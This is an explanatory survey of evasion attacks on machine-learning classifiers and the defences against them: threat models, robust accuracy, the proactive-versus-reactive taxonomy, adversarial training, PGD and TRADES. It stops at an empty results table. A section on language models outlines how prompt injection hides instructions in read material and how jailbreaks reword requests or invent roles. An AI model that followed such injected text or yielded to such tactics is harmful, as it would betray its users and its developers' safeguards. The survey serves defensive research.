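# Proactive and reactive defences against evasion attacks: adversarial training, input screening and sanitisation

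## Evasion attacks and how defences are measured

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model errs in the attacker's favour. The attacker does not alter the model or its training data. For example, a spammer may misspell words that an email filter has learned to associate with spam, or a malware author may add code that never runs so that a detector classifies the program as harmless. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A defender can retrain the model on simulated attacks, reject suspicious inputs, clean inputs before the model receives them, or wait for real attacks and learn from them.

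Poisoning differs from evasion in that the attacker corrupts the data the model learns from. In spam filtering, a spammer who adds innocent words to a message to get it delivered is practising evasion. In 2008 work described by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, Nelson and colleagues instead put long runs of innocent words into "spam" intended for a filter's training set. A filter trained on such messages learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. The distinction is less clear when a filter retrains on the mail it receives, because an attacker can then tamper with the training data by sending messages.

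Research on evasion grew out of spam filtering. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. NIST traces the field back further, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. For some years many researchers hoped that nonlinear models would hold up better, but in 2013 Biggio's group evaded such models, including neural networks, by following the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in which the score changes fastest. Szegedy and colleagues arrived at much the same method in 2014 while studying what deep image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would alter an image's label and expected to see changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost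 invisible.

### Threat models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence. The threat model defines the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Without it, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

An attacker may want to cause any error or a specific one. For example, someone attacking an image classifier may want it to label a cat as anything other than a cat, or specifically as a dog. In malware detection, the attacker usually wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless, since there is little to gain from having a harmless program flagged.

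An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which covers the model's architecture, its parameters and the details of any defence, to black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In between are grey-box cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Withholding the model gives limited protection. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and adversarial examples made for one model often work on another. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the model. Anyone attacking an animal recogniser, for example, knows that it takes in pixels and that it learned from pictures of animals.

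Carlini and colleagues therefore want defences tested on the assumption that the attacker knows how they work, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence it faces. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence, and only the threat model limits what the attack may do.

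Capability is what the attacker may change. For images, the usual limit is on the size of the change. If x is the original and x′ the altered version, the attacker may pick any x′ with ‖x′−x‖ ≤ ε, where the double bars denote a measure of distance and ε (epsilon) is the budget. Under the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, no pixel value may change by more than ε, and a common budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 256. The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, limits the change as a whole. Both limits are meant to keep the change too small to alter what the picture shows, so if the model's answer changes, the new answer is wrong. With malware, the attacker may instead change the program a great deal, provided it still does its damage.

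Real attackers have no reason to stay inside the ε limit. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by mathematical optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change threat model is highly limited. They argue for keeping it because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers without that limit too, so passing the test is a minimum requirement.

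### One attack worked by hand

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the products and takes the label from the sign of the total, w·x. If an input has 21 features, one of value 1 and twenty of value 0.1, and every weight is 1, the total is 1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3. The classifier therefore labels the input positive, with a margin of 3.

An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε = 0.2 does the most damage by lowering every feature with a positive weight and raising every feature with a negative one, each by the full ε. Each change reduces the margin by ε times the absolute value of that feature's weight, so together they reduce it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Here that is 0.2 × 21 = 4.2, so the margin drops from 3 to −1.2 and the label flips.

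The strong feature has only fallen from 1 to 0.8, while the twenty weak ones account for 4.0 of the 4.2 in total damage. A classifier that used only the strong feature would have started with a smaller margin, 1, but kept 0.8 of it. If a coin toss decided the direction of each 0.2 step, most of the steps would cancel out and the label would flip about once in 9,000 tries. Testing a model with random noise is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under attack.

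In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based a general explanation on this sum. The permitted change to each feature stays fixed however many features there are, while the damage grows with their number, and an image has many pixels. They tested the idea on logistic regression, a linear method for which this attack is exactly the worst possible under the maximum norm. Their classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under attack with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them after a change of this size.

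They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around any given input. An attack built on that assumption, with the same budget, made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. The attack's success does not prove that the explanation is right, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends between them than along a random direction. Summing the effects of the small changes gives the exact total effect for linear classifiers. For deep networks, it gives the right intuition that many small changes add up, but this is probably not the whole cause of the failure.

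### The measures

Clean accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Relying on it means assuming that future inputs will resemble those already collected. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) point out in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that an adversary who adapts to the classifier violates this assumption.

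Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the threat model. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly, and two attacks each make it misclassify 30 of those 95, with 20 images in common. Together the attacks break 40 images, so robust accuracy is 55%, whereas testing with either attack alone would give 65%. Counting image by image is the right method because an attacker needs only one attack that works. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) turned this into a routine test, AutoAttack, which counts an input as broken if any one of four attacks succeeds, and applied it to more than 50 models from 35 published defences.

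Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In the example, it is 42% (40 of 95) if only images the model first classified correctly count as targets, and 45% (45 of 100) if the five it had already got wrong count too. Papers differ on this, so two success rates are comparable only when they use the same denominator.

Evaluations of defences that reject inputs also need to report the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate inputs that a screen wrongly flags. Even at a rate of 1%, a service that handles a million legitimate requests a day would turn away 10,000 of them.

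A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one. True robust accuracy is a worst case: an input with correct label y counts only if the model f gives f(x′) = y for *every* permitted x′. In symbols it is the average, over inputs, of

min over ‖x′−x‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(x′) = y],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For the linear classifier, ε‖w‖₁ gives the answer outright. For a deep network the exact calculation is usually out of reach, so testers search for a harmful x′ instead. When they find one, the input is certainly not robust. When they find none, a better search might still succeed. Every correction can therefore only bring the figure down.

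A defence can look far stronger than it is when the attack used to test it is weak. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files when the detector used a nonlinear classifier. They suspected that the nonlinearity gave the protection. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack was good enough for linear classifiers but too crude for nonlinear ones. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack from Biggio's group against PDF detectors of this kind and found them vulnerable. Some defences also look stronger than they are because they scramble the gradients that an attacker would follow, so the search fails even though the harmful inputs still exist.

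Certified methods prove mathematically that no permitted change to certain inputs will alter the model's answer. The model's true accuracy under attack therefore cannot be lower than the share of inputs certified as correct. According to NIST, some of these methods reduce accuracy and others require heavy computation.

Even a reliable accuracy figure applies only to the ε at which it was measured. In the worked example, an attacker can't change the label with a budget below 3/21, about 0.14, but can with any larger budget. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against an increasing budget, because the classifier that is most accurate on clean inputs may be the one whose accuracy collapses at a smaller budget.

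### Language models

Two attacks on language models fit the definition of evasion, since both work through the input at the time of use. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. The user is often the victim. In a jailbreak, the attacker, who is normally the user, words a request so that the model gives help its developer meant it to refuse. NIST attributes much of the problem to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. It uses "evasion" only for attacks on classifiers and lists these two attacks separately. It calls the kind of prompt injection described here "indirect prompt injection".

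Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ from small image perturbations in how much the attacker may change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that image researchers needed a distance because the right answer depends on the input, so replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an attack. A rule against harmful output applies to every input, so a jailbreak has no original x to stay close to, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. The attacker can reword the request, invent a role for the model to play, or spread the request over a long conversation. Without a set of permitted changes, the minimum in the formula above is taken over all possible text. Prompt injection does start from an original document, but researchers have not agreed on a distance to limit how far the attacker may depart from it.

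Success is also harder to recognise. Evaluators can check whether a label is wrong, but whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgement, and researchers commonly use a second language model to decide. Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when it contains nothing dangerous. Evaluators also have to measure how much usefulness a defence removes, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. This is hard too, because no single test set covers everything that people do with these models.

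The upper-bound problem is worse for language models. Text comes in discrete units, so gradients are a poor guide in the search for attacks, and Rando and colleagues judged in 2025 that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) observes that automated attacks typically fall well short of a 100% success rate even against models with no defence. A low success rate against a defended model is weak evidence that the defence works, because the attacks might have failed without it.

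## Two meanings of "proactive" and "reactive"

Researchers use "proactive" and "reactive" in two ways when they classify defences against evasion. Some classify by timing, calling a defence proactive if the defender prepared it before an attack and reactive if the defender built it in response to one. Others classify by stage, calling a defence proactive if it changes the model during training and reactive if it deals with inputs once the model is in use. The labels often conflict, as when a company adds a noise-removing filter to its image classifier before launch, which is proactive by timing but reactive by stage.

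### Timing: two arms races

The timing sense comes from computer security, where attackers and defenders keep responding to each other's moves. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio et al.) used it to contrast two kinds of arms race, and *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) broke each into four steps.

In the reactive race, the attacker analyses the system and devises an attack. The designer then analyses the attack and develops a countermeasure, usually by retraining the classifier on the new samples or adding new features. For example, a spammer might discover that a filter treats "cheap" as a sign of spam, and write "che4p" instead. The designer collects the messages that got through and retrains the filter on them, so "che4p" becomes a sign of spam too. The spammer then tries another spelling, and the cycle repeats.

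In the proactive race, the designer models the attacker, simulates an attack, evaluates its impact and, if the impact is serious, develops a countermeasure. The countermeasure may introduce new weaknesses, so the designer repeats the cycle on the revised design before putting it into use. Once the designer has written down a threat model, finding the best attack becomes an optimisation problem that the designer can try to solve.

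Roli, Biggio and Fumera used this procedure to find a new weakness in face recognition systems that update themselves. It is a poisoning attack, but the procedure is the same for evasion. The system in their example stores the average of five images of each user's face. Whenever a new image matches this average closely enough, the system adds it and drops the oldest, so the stored face keeps up as the user's appearance changes. Their imagined attacker claims to be the victim and shows the camera a series of printed faces, each close enough to the stored average for the system to add it, so the average drifts towards the attacker's face. In their simulation of one attacker and one victim, the system was likely to accept the attacker as the victim after about half of the fake images. The attack also worked when the attacker did not know the stored average and started from a similar photograph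 of the victim.

Roli and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect proactive work to slow down the reactive race, because attackers need more time, skill and resources to find a weakness that the designer has not already closed. They do not measure the delay. They recommend the proactive race as a complement to the reactive one, which is still needed because attackers change and the designer's model of them leaves out whatever the designer does not know.

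The two races also have different aims. Biggio and colleagues explain that people who test classifiers on data that changes over time ask how quickly the classifier recovers after a change, whereas people who evaluate proactively ask which attacks to counter before launch. A calculation shows why both aims matter. If attackers need T days to find an attack that works and the defender then needs R days to repair the system, the system is exposed for R/(T+R) of the time. With T = 20 and R = 5, that is 20%. Either doubling T to 40 or halving R to 2.5 reduces exposure to 11%. The calculation assumes that each repair stops the attack completely and that the attackers then have to start again.

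Security guidelines traditionally favour the proactive approach. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) follow these guidelines but acknowledge that a purely reactive learner can compete with proactive security in certain abstract models.

A simulated attack is useful only if a real attacker could carry it out. *SoK* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) illustrates this with Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. The server in the example closes any connection that has been silent for 30 seconds, so the attack sends its packets at intervals of 20 to 30 seconds. A program trying to fool an intrusion detector might change the shortest and longest intervals to 22 and 28 seconds, and the attack would still work. With 18 and 32 seconds, the server would close the connection before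 the latest packets arrived, and the attack would be harmless. A shortest interval of 26 seconds with a longest of 24 is impossible. All three versions might fool the detector, but only the first is a threat, so a designer who counts all three as successful attacks misjudges the danger.

Designers can correct such mistakes by observing real attacks. Biggio and Roli suggest checking whether attackers behave as the designer assumed, and using their actual attacks to improve the simulation. Designers can therefore use each race to improve the other.

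### Image spam

Image spam is the standard example of a reactive race. Early filters analysed the text of a message, so spammers put the text into an attached picture. Biggio and Roli date the trick to 2005, while Biggio, Corona and colleagues date it to 2006. In both accounts, spammers sent huge volumes of image spam in 2006 and 2007.

Defenders responded by computing a short code, or signature, from each known spam image and blocking any image whose signature matched. They also used optical character recognition (OCR) software to read the text in suspect images and passed that text to the ordinary text filter. Spammers then added random noise to their images. The noise defeated the signatures by making each copy differ from the images on file, and it made the text hard for OCR software to read. Websites were using much the same distortion in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out spammers'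 programs.

In the next round, defenders trained classifiers to distinguish images attached to spam from the photographs and charts that people attach to legitimate mail. These classifiers used the images' visual features and did not need to read the text.

Image spam then declined, but Roli, Biggio and Fumera call the cause debatable. The new classifiers may have deterred spammers, or the images may have cost too much to produce and send. The episode shows how a reactive race unfolds, but it is weak evidence that reactive defences succeed.

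The cost of sending spam may also have been part of the defence. Biggio, Corona and colleagues consider what spammers could have done next if the arms race had continued. Spammers could have got past the visual classifiers by making their images resemble legitimate ones, but this would have required more colours and elements, and the larger files would have cost more to send. This reasoning is proactive, even though the defence began as a reaction, because the researchers work out the attacker's next move and find that the existing defence already makes it expensive.

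### Which defences count as which

Biggio and Roli sort defences by timing and list three reactive measures: timely detection of attacks, frequent retraining and verification of decisions. To detect new attacks early, defenders can share information or run honeypots, which are online services left vulnerable on purpose to collect fresh spam and malware. They then retrain the classifier on the new samples, and may add features or separate attack detectors. Software that detects changes in incoming data can automate part of this work. Human experts also check the classifier's decisions against the training data and the true labels.

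Security by design, one of the two branches of their proactive list, assumes a white-box attacker. It includes learning methods that take attacks into account, such as the spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues repeatedly retrained on simulated attacks in 2004. It also includes detectors that reject any input too far from the training data.

Security by obscurity is meant to counter grey-box and black-box attackers, who have to probe the system with queries. The defender may collect training data at different times and places, use a classifier that is hard to reverse-engineer, deny access to the model and its data, or randomise the output so that attackers get unreliable feedback. The defender may also watch for suspicious query patterns. Biggio and Roli warn that obscurity does not always help. When a defence hides the model's gradients, an attacker can train a substitute model and use its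 gradients instead.

In 2014, Biggio and colleagues linked the proactive arms race to security by design and contrasted it with security by obscurity. The later list counts both as proactive. This is consistent if "proactive" refers to timing, since a defender who hides details of the system before anyone attacks it is preparing for an attack, whether or not the preparation works.

Detection appears in both lists, with different meanings. On the reactive list, it means noticing that a new kind of attack is in use, so that the defender can respond. On the proactive list, it means testing individual inputs, or sequences of queries, with a mechanism already in place. Screening and sanitisation therefore count as proactive by timing if the defender designed them for attacks that had not yet occurred.

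### Stage: where the defence acts

Other surveys instead class screening and sanitisation as reactive. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) defines reactive defences as those that leave the model unchanged and act on an input before it reaches the model. It divides these into methods that detect adversarial examples and methods that transform every input. Proactive defences, in its terms, build a model that is robust to small changes in the input, for example through adversarial training or a new network architecture. A third class, obfuscation, hides the model's sensitive traits, such as its gradients. If defences were classified by timing, obfuscation would usually be proactive.

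A little notation makes the difference clear. A training-time defence changes the model's parameters, written θ (theta). Adversarial training, for example, looks for

min over θ of max over ‖x′−x‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x′, y),

averaged over the training inputs. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label y. The inner maximum finds the permitted change that does the most damage, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce that damage.

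A run-time defence does not change the model's parameters θ. If f is the model and T a sanitiser, the system returns f(T(x)) instead of f(x). A screen computes a suspicion score s(x) and passes x to the model only if the score is below a threshold.

These expressions do not depend on how the defender learned of the attack. The x′ used in training may come from a simulation or from last month's spam, and so may the attacks used to tune T or s. Timing and stage are therefore separate properties.

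There is some logic in calling run-time defences "reactive", since a screen responds to each input as it arrives. But so does the trained model, and in both cases the defender may have made all the important decisions months earlier.

Confusing the two senses can lead to wrong conclusions. The 2018 catalogue by Serban and colleagues lists 15 detection methods, all under "reactive", and marks 14 of them as defeated. These verdicts concern detectors that researchers built and other researchers then broke. They do not show that learning from observed attacks fails, though a reader who takes "reactive" to refer to timing might conclude that.

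Spam and malware filters are a further problem for the stage sense. A spam filter is a trained model, but it is also a screen that tests the mail service's inputs and rejects some of them. Retraining the filter is proactive by stage if the defender is protecting the filter, because it changes the model, but reactive if the defender is protecting the mailbox behind it, because it improves a run-time screen.

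A single source can also use the terms inconsistently. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson et al., 2022) defines proactive approaches as those that strengthen the model, and reactive approaches as those that detect attacks and deal with them regardless of the model. It classes denoising as proactive and input reconstruction as reactive, although input reconstruction and one of the two forms of denoising it describes both clean the input before the model receives it.

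Pauling and colleagues do not base their definitions on whether a defence leaves normal inputs largely unchanged, although one could defend this arrangement by arguing that reconstruction does so while a denoiser treats all inputs alike. In the 2018 catalogue, methods that transform every input count as reactive.

Feature squeezing shows the conflict most clearly. It simplifies an image, for instance by reducing the number of colours, and compares the model's outputs for the original and simplified versions. If the outputs differ by more than a set amount, the defender treats the image as an attack. Pauling, Gimson and colleagues list feature squeezing as proactive because they see it as a kind of denoising, while the 2018 catalogue lists it as reactive because it is a kind of detection. Both descriptions are accurate.

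### The objection that the threat is already known

Serban, Poll and Visser dropped their earlier scheme two years after their catalogue. In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), they define the two words by timing. A reactive defender improves the system as new attacks come to light, and a proactive one tries to anticipate them. But they decline to sort defences this way. Most research on adversarial examples deals with small changes to an image, a threat researchers already know about, so most of the defences in the literature are arguably reactive.

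They divide defences into "guards", which stand in front of the model, and "defences by design", which alter it. Guards include detectors and input transformations. Defences by design include adversarial training, special architectures and certified methods. The new names keep the old division by stage but no longer imply anything about timing.

The objection depends on what it means for an attack to be known. Researchers devised and published the small-change attacks, so a defender can prepare for one without ever having met an outside attacker who uses it. If publication were enough to make a defence reactive, a proactive defender would have to prepare for attacks that nobody had yet described. But simulating such an attack would make it known, and the defence would then be reactive. Almost nothing would count as proactive, including the simulated race that gave the term its meaning.

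A more useful test is whether the defender's knowledge comes from attacks that outsiders have carried out. By that test, adversarial training against small image changes is normally proactive.

The objection does identify a real limit on foresight, because defenders may prepare thoroughly for an attack that attackers have little reason to use. The 2018 catalogue discusses research in which small changes to a stop sign fool a self-driving car, and points out that an attacker could more easily cover or remove the sign. A defence against the small changes would still be proactive, but the defender would have anticipated the wrong attack.

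The history of the field probably explains why the two senses diverged. Serban and colleagues observe that before 2014 most work concerned security systems, such as spam and virus detectors, while later work dealt with the security of any machine learning application. People who run spam filters receive real attacks every day, so it matters to them whether a defence came before or after an attack. Researchers who study image classifiers mostly make their own attacks. Nearly all their defences would have fallen into one class if sorted by timing, so it was more useful to sort them by stage.

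### Hard cases

Biggio, Fumera and Roli describe a proactive race in which the designer simulates attacks, and does so before launch. Some real defences meet only one of these two conditions.

A company might train a malware detector on last year's attacks before putting it on sale. Although the company acts before launch and before anyone has attacked this particular product, the detector is reactive because the company learned about the attacks by observing them in use. The detector is likely to be weak against new kinds of attack, since its examples show what attackers did last year and the company has not tried to work out what they will do next. Changing the launch date would not alter this. If the company also generates new attacks and trains on them, that part of the defence is proactive.

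The reverse happens when a company employs testers to attack a model already in service and retrains it on whatever they find. This defence is proactive because the company's own staff produced the failure and no outsider had used the attack. That holds even though the model is in use, the company is responding to a failure it has seen, and retraining is on Biggio and Roli's reactive list. If the testers are merely reproducing an attack that a customer reported, the defence is reactive.

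A third difficulty is that a patch can stop more than the attack that prompted it. The visual classifiers built in response to image spam could also recognise spam pictures that nobody had sent before. In their 2020 survey, Serban, Poll and Visser say that reactive security can protect only against known attacks, which is true of an exact signature but too strong as a general statement. Security companies adopted machine learning partly because, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues explain, a trained classifier might still catch the minor variations that let attackers escape signatures. How widely a defence protects is a separate question from how it originated, and only testing on new attacks can answer it.

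A defence is mixed if the defender generates hundreds of variants of an observed attack and trains on them all. Responding to the original attack is reactive, and preparing for variants that no attacker has yet used is proactive. An evaluation should test the two parts separately, because success against the original attack does not show that the defender guessed the right variants.

### The terms adopted

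The table combines the source of the defender's knowledge with the place where the defence acts.

| Where knowledge of the attack comes from | The defence changes the model (training-time) | The defence acts on inputs (run-time) |
|---|---|---|
| The defender foresaw or simulated it (proactive) | Retraining a spam filter on simulated attacks | Before launch, adding a screen that rejects inputs far from the training data, or a filter that removes noise |
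| Outsiders used it and the defender observed it (reactive) | Retraining a spam filter on messages containing "che4p" | Blocking pictures that match known spam images, or adding OCR after image spam appears |

Retraining on simulated attacks is proactive in both senses, and blocking known spam images is reactive in both. The noise filter is proactive by timing but reactive by stage, and the reverse is true of the filter that learned "che4p".

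From here on, "proactive" and "reactive" refer only to timing, judged by where the defender's knowledge of the attack came from. "Training-time" and "run-time" describe the stage. The timing sense keeps the original terms because it has no equally familiar substitute and is needed to ask whether anticipating attacks works better than responding to them.

The labels apply to each change a defender makes, not to a product for its whole life. A designer may proactively train a spam filter against simulated misspellings before release, then reactively update it a week later when spammers use a misspelling the designer had not thought of.

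## Adversarial training of classifiers

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels, usually alongside normal inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calls it the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defences.

### From spam filters to neural networks

The idea of adversarial training is as old as research on evasion. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues assigned a penalty to each change a hypothetical spammer could make to a message, worked out which changes would get spam past their filter with the lowest total penalty, and rebuilt the filter to expect those changes. The spammer can respond to the rebuilt filter, so the designer has to repeat the process.

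Li, Vorobeychik and Chen set out a general procedure for retraining classifiers on simulated attacks in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016). The designer trains a classifier, simulates an attacker modifying each malicious example in the training data to evade it, adds the successful modifications to the data with the label "malicious", and trains again. The process stops when the simulated attacker finds no new successful modifications. Since the data set keeps the attacks from every round, each new classifier learns from the earlier attacks as well as the latest ones.

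Training a large neural network from scratch in every round would be expensive. Goodfellow and colleagues instead made the attack part of training, with a loss that mixes the original input x and its attacked version x′:

α·J(θ, x, y) + (1−α)·J(θ, x′, y).

J is the loss, as before, and α, which they set to 0.5, is the weight on the original input's loss. They made x′ with the fast gradient sign method, which brightens or darkens every pixel by ε, whichever would raise the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of digits attacked in this way before adversarial training and 17.9% afterwards, but the second figure was measured against the same one-step attack that the network had trained on.

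Madry and colleagues replaced the mixture with a worst-case loss in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Their objective is the min-max expression given earlier, in which the inner maximum is the loss under the worst permitted change and training adjusts θ to reduce it. It needs no separate term for the original input because the original is a permitted x′, with a change of zero, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the loss on the original.

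### The training loop

No one can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training uses an attack to approximate it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a typical version for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Leaving out some refinements, it goes like this:

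1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change to each, within a budget of 8/255 per pixel value.
2. Find the direction in which each pixel value would have to move to raise the current model's loss, and move it 2/255 that way.
3. If a pixel value is now more than 8/255 from its original, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images, discard those images, and go back to step 1 with a new batch.

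The attack in steps 1 to 4 is projected gradient descent (PGD). Its ten gradient steps can move a pixel value by up to 20/255 in total, which is enough to cross the permitted range of width 16/255.

Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one. Researchers therefore use shorter attacks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used classifiers trained on three-step attacks. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) used five steps and saved more time by going through the data only ten times.

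Stored attacks on the training images soon stop being useful, although computing them once would take much less computation than repeating the attack during training. The linear classifier described earlier has 21 weights of 1, and its input has one strong feature of value 1 and twenty weak ones of value 0.1. An attack with ε = 0.2 lowers the strong feature to 0.8 and each weak one to −0.1. Suppose the defender stores this attacked input and trains on both it and the original. One classifier that gets both right has a weight of 1 on the strong feature, 1 on ten of the weak features and −1 on the other ten. The weak features cancel out, so the classifier scores 1 on the original and 0.8 on the stored attack.

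A new attack on this classifier would lower the features with positive weights and raise those with negative weights. This reduces the score by 0.2 × 21 = 4.2, to −3.2, which is worse than the undefended classifier's −1.2. The stored data does not penalise these weights, but an attack generated against the current model exposes their weakness at the next update.

### What the worst-case loss favours

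The classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the same attack, as shown earlier. Adversarial training leads to this classifier because it computes the loss on attacked inputs.

For logistic regression, the loss on an input with margin m is log(1 + e^−m). The worst attack under the maximum norm reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

log(1 + e^−(m − ε‖w‖₁)).

The table gives both losses for the two classifiers.

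| Classifier | Clean margin | Clean loss | Attacked margin | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 features | 3 | 0.05 | −1.2 | 1.46 |
| Strong feature only | 1 | 0.31 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

Normal training selects the first classifier, while worst-case training selects the second. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.1 to the margin, but the attack subtracts 0.2, so worst-case training pushes that weight towards zero. A unit of weight on the strong feature adds 1, and the attack subtracts only 0.2. With the mixed loss, the choice depends on α. If these were the only two classifiers available, the mixed loss would be lower for the vulnerable one whenever the weight on the clean input was above about 0.8.

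Statisticians often keep a model simple by adding a penalty on ‖w‖₁ to the loss, and this penalty applies however well the classifier does. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training instead subtracts the penalty from the margin, so it has little effect on inputs that the classifier gets right by a wide margin.

Ignoring the weak features can lower clean accuracy. Suppose the strong feature is misleading in 5% of inputs, with a value of −1, while the weak features are still 0.1 each. The classifier that uses all the features scores −1 + 2 = 1 on these inputs and gets them right, so its clean accuracy is 100%. The strong-feature classifier gets them wrong, so its clean accuracy is 95%. Under attack, however, the first classifier gets every input wrong, while the second still gets 95% right.

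This loss of accuracy depends on the attacker's budget ε. With ε = 0.2 the attacker can reverse the sign of every weak feature, so these features mislead the classifier under attack. With ε = 0.05 the attacker can only halve them. A classifier that used only the weak features would then have a margin of 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 1 on every input under attack, and would make no errors with or without an attack.

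Researchers disagree about how much of the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is unavoidable in real networks. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that finds the trade-off inherent, and work by Pang and colleagues arguing that a different definition of robustness could reconcile the two goals. Some of the lost accuracy comes from poor training. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, a better training method raised one ImageNet model's clean accuracy from 62.34% to 69.10% and its robust accuracy at 4/255 from 28.81% to 34.62%. *Generalist++* (2025) reports smaller gains, with clean accuracy rising from 64.02% to 65.48% and robust accuracy rising by 0.92 points.

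### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) made the balance between robustness and accuracy an explicit setting. It split a model's errors under attack into two kinds: inputs the model misclassifies even without an attack, and inputs it classifies correctly but that lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change pushes them over. In the earlier example of 100 test images, the model misclassified 5 clean images and attacks caused it to misclassify another 40, so its 45% robust error is 5 points of the first kind and 40 of the second.

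Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

J(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖x′−x‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term is the normal loss on the clean input. D measures how far the model's output probabilities for x′ differ from those for x, and β weights this difference. At β = 0 this is normal training. As β grows, training puts more weight on keeping the model's output constant around each input, even where that makes it misclassify some clean inputs. The second term is not enough on its own, because a model that gave the same output for every image would reduce it to zero.

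The mixed loss compares the model's output on x′ with the correct label. The second term of TRADES does not use the label, so it can be computed on unlabelled images. For this term, the simulated attacker searches for the perturbation that changes the model's output most.

On CIFAR-10, the TRADES model has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08%. An early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard lists the model by Madry and colleagues, which has the same architecture, at 87.14% and 44.04%. TRADES is therefore about 2 points lower in clean accuracy and 9 points higher in robust accuracy, although its perturbation budget was very slightly smaller (7.9/255 instead of 8/255). The new loss may not account for all of the improvement, since Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) reached 85.34% and 53.42% with PGD training on a wider network. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*,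 they explain that robust accuracy on new images starts to fall partway through training, and that stopping early avoids most of the decline.

A defender can also adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy after training. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method by Bai and colleagues, combines the outputs of a normal classifier and a robust one. On CIFAR-10, it has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%.

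### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks described earlier. It excludes defences that give an attacker no gradient to follow, that behave randomly, or that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these often only make attacks harder to find. If a stronger attack reduces a listed model's accuracy further, the leaderboard adopts the lower figure.

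| Images and budget (maximum norm) | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
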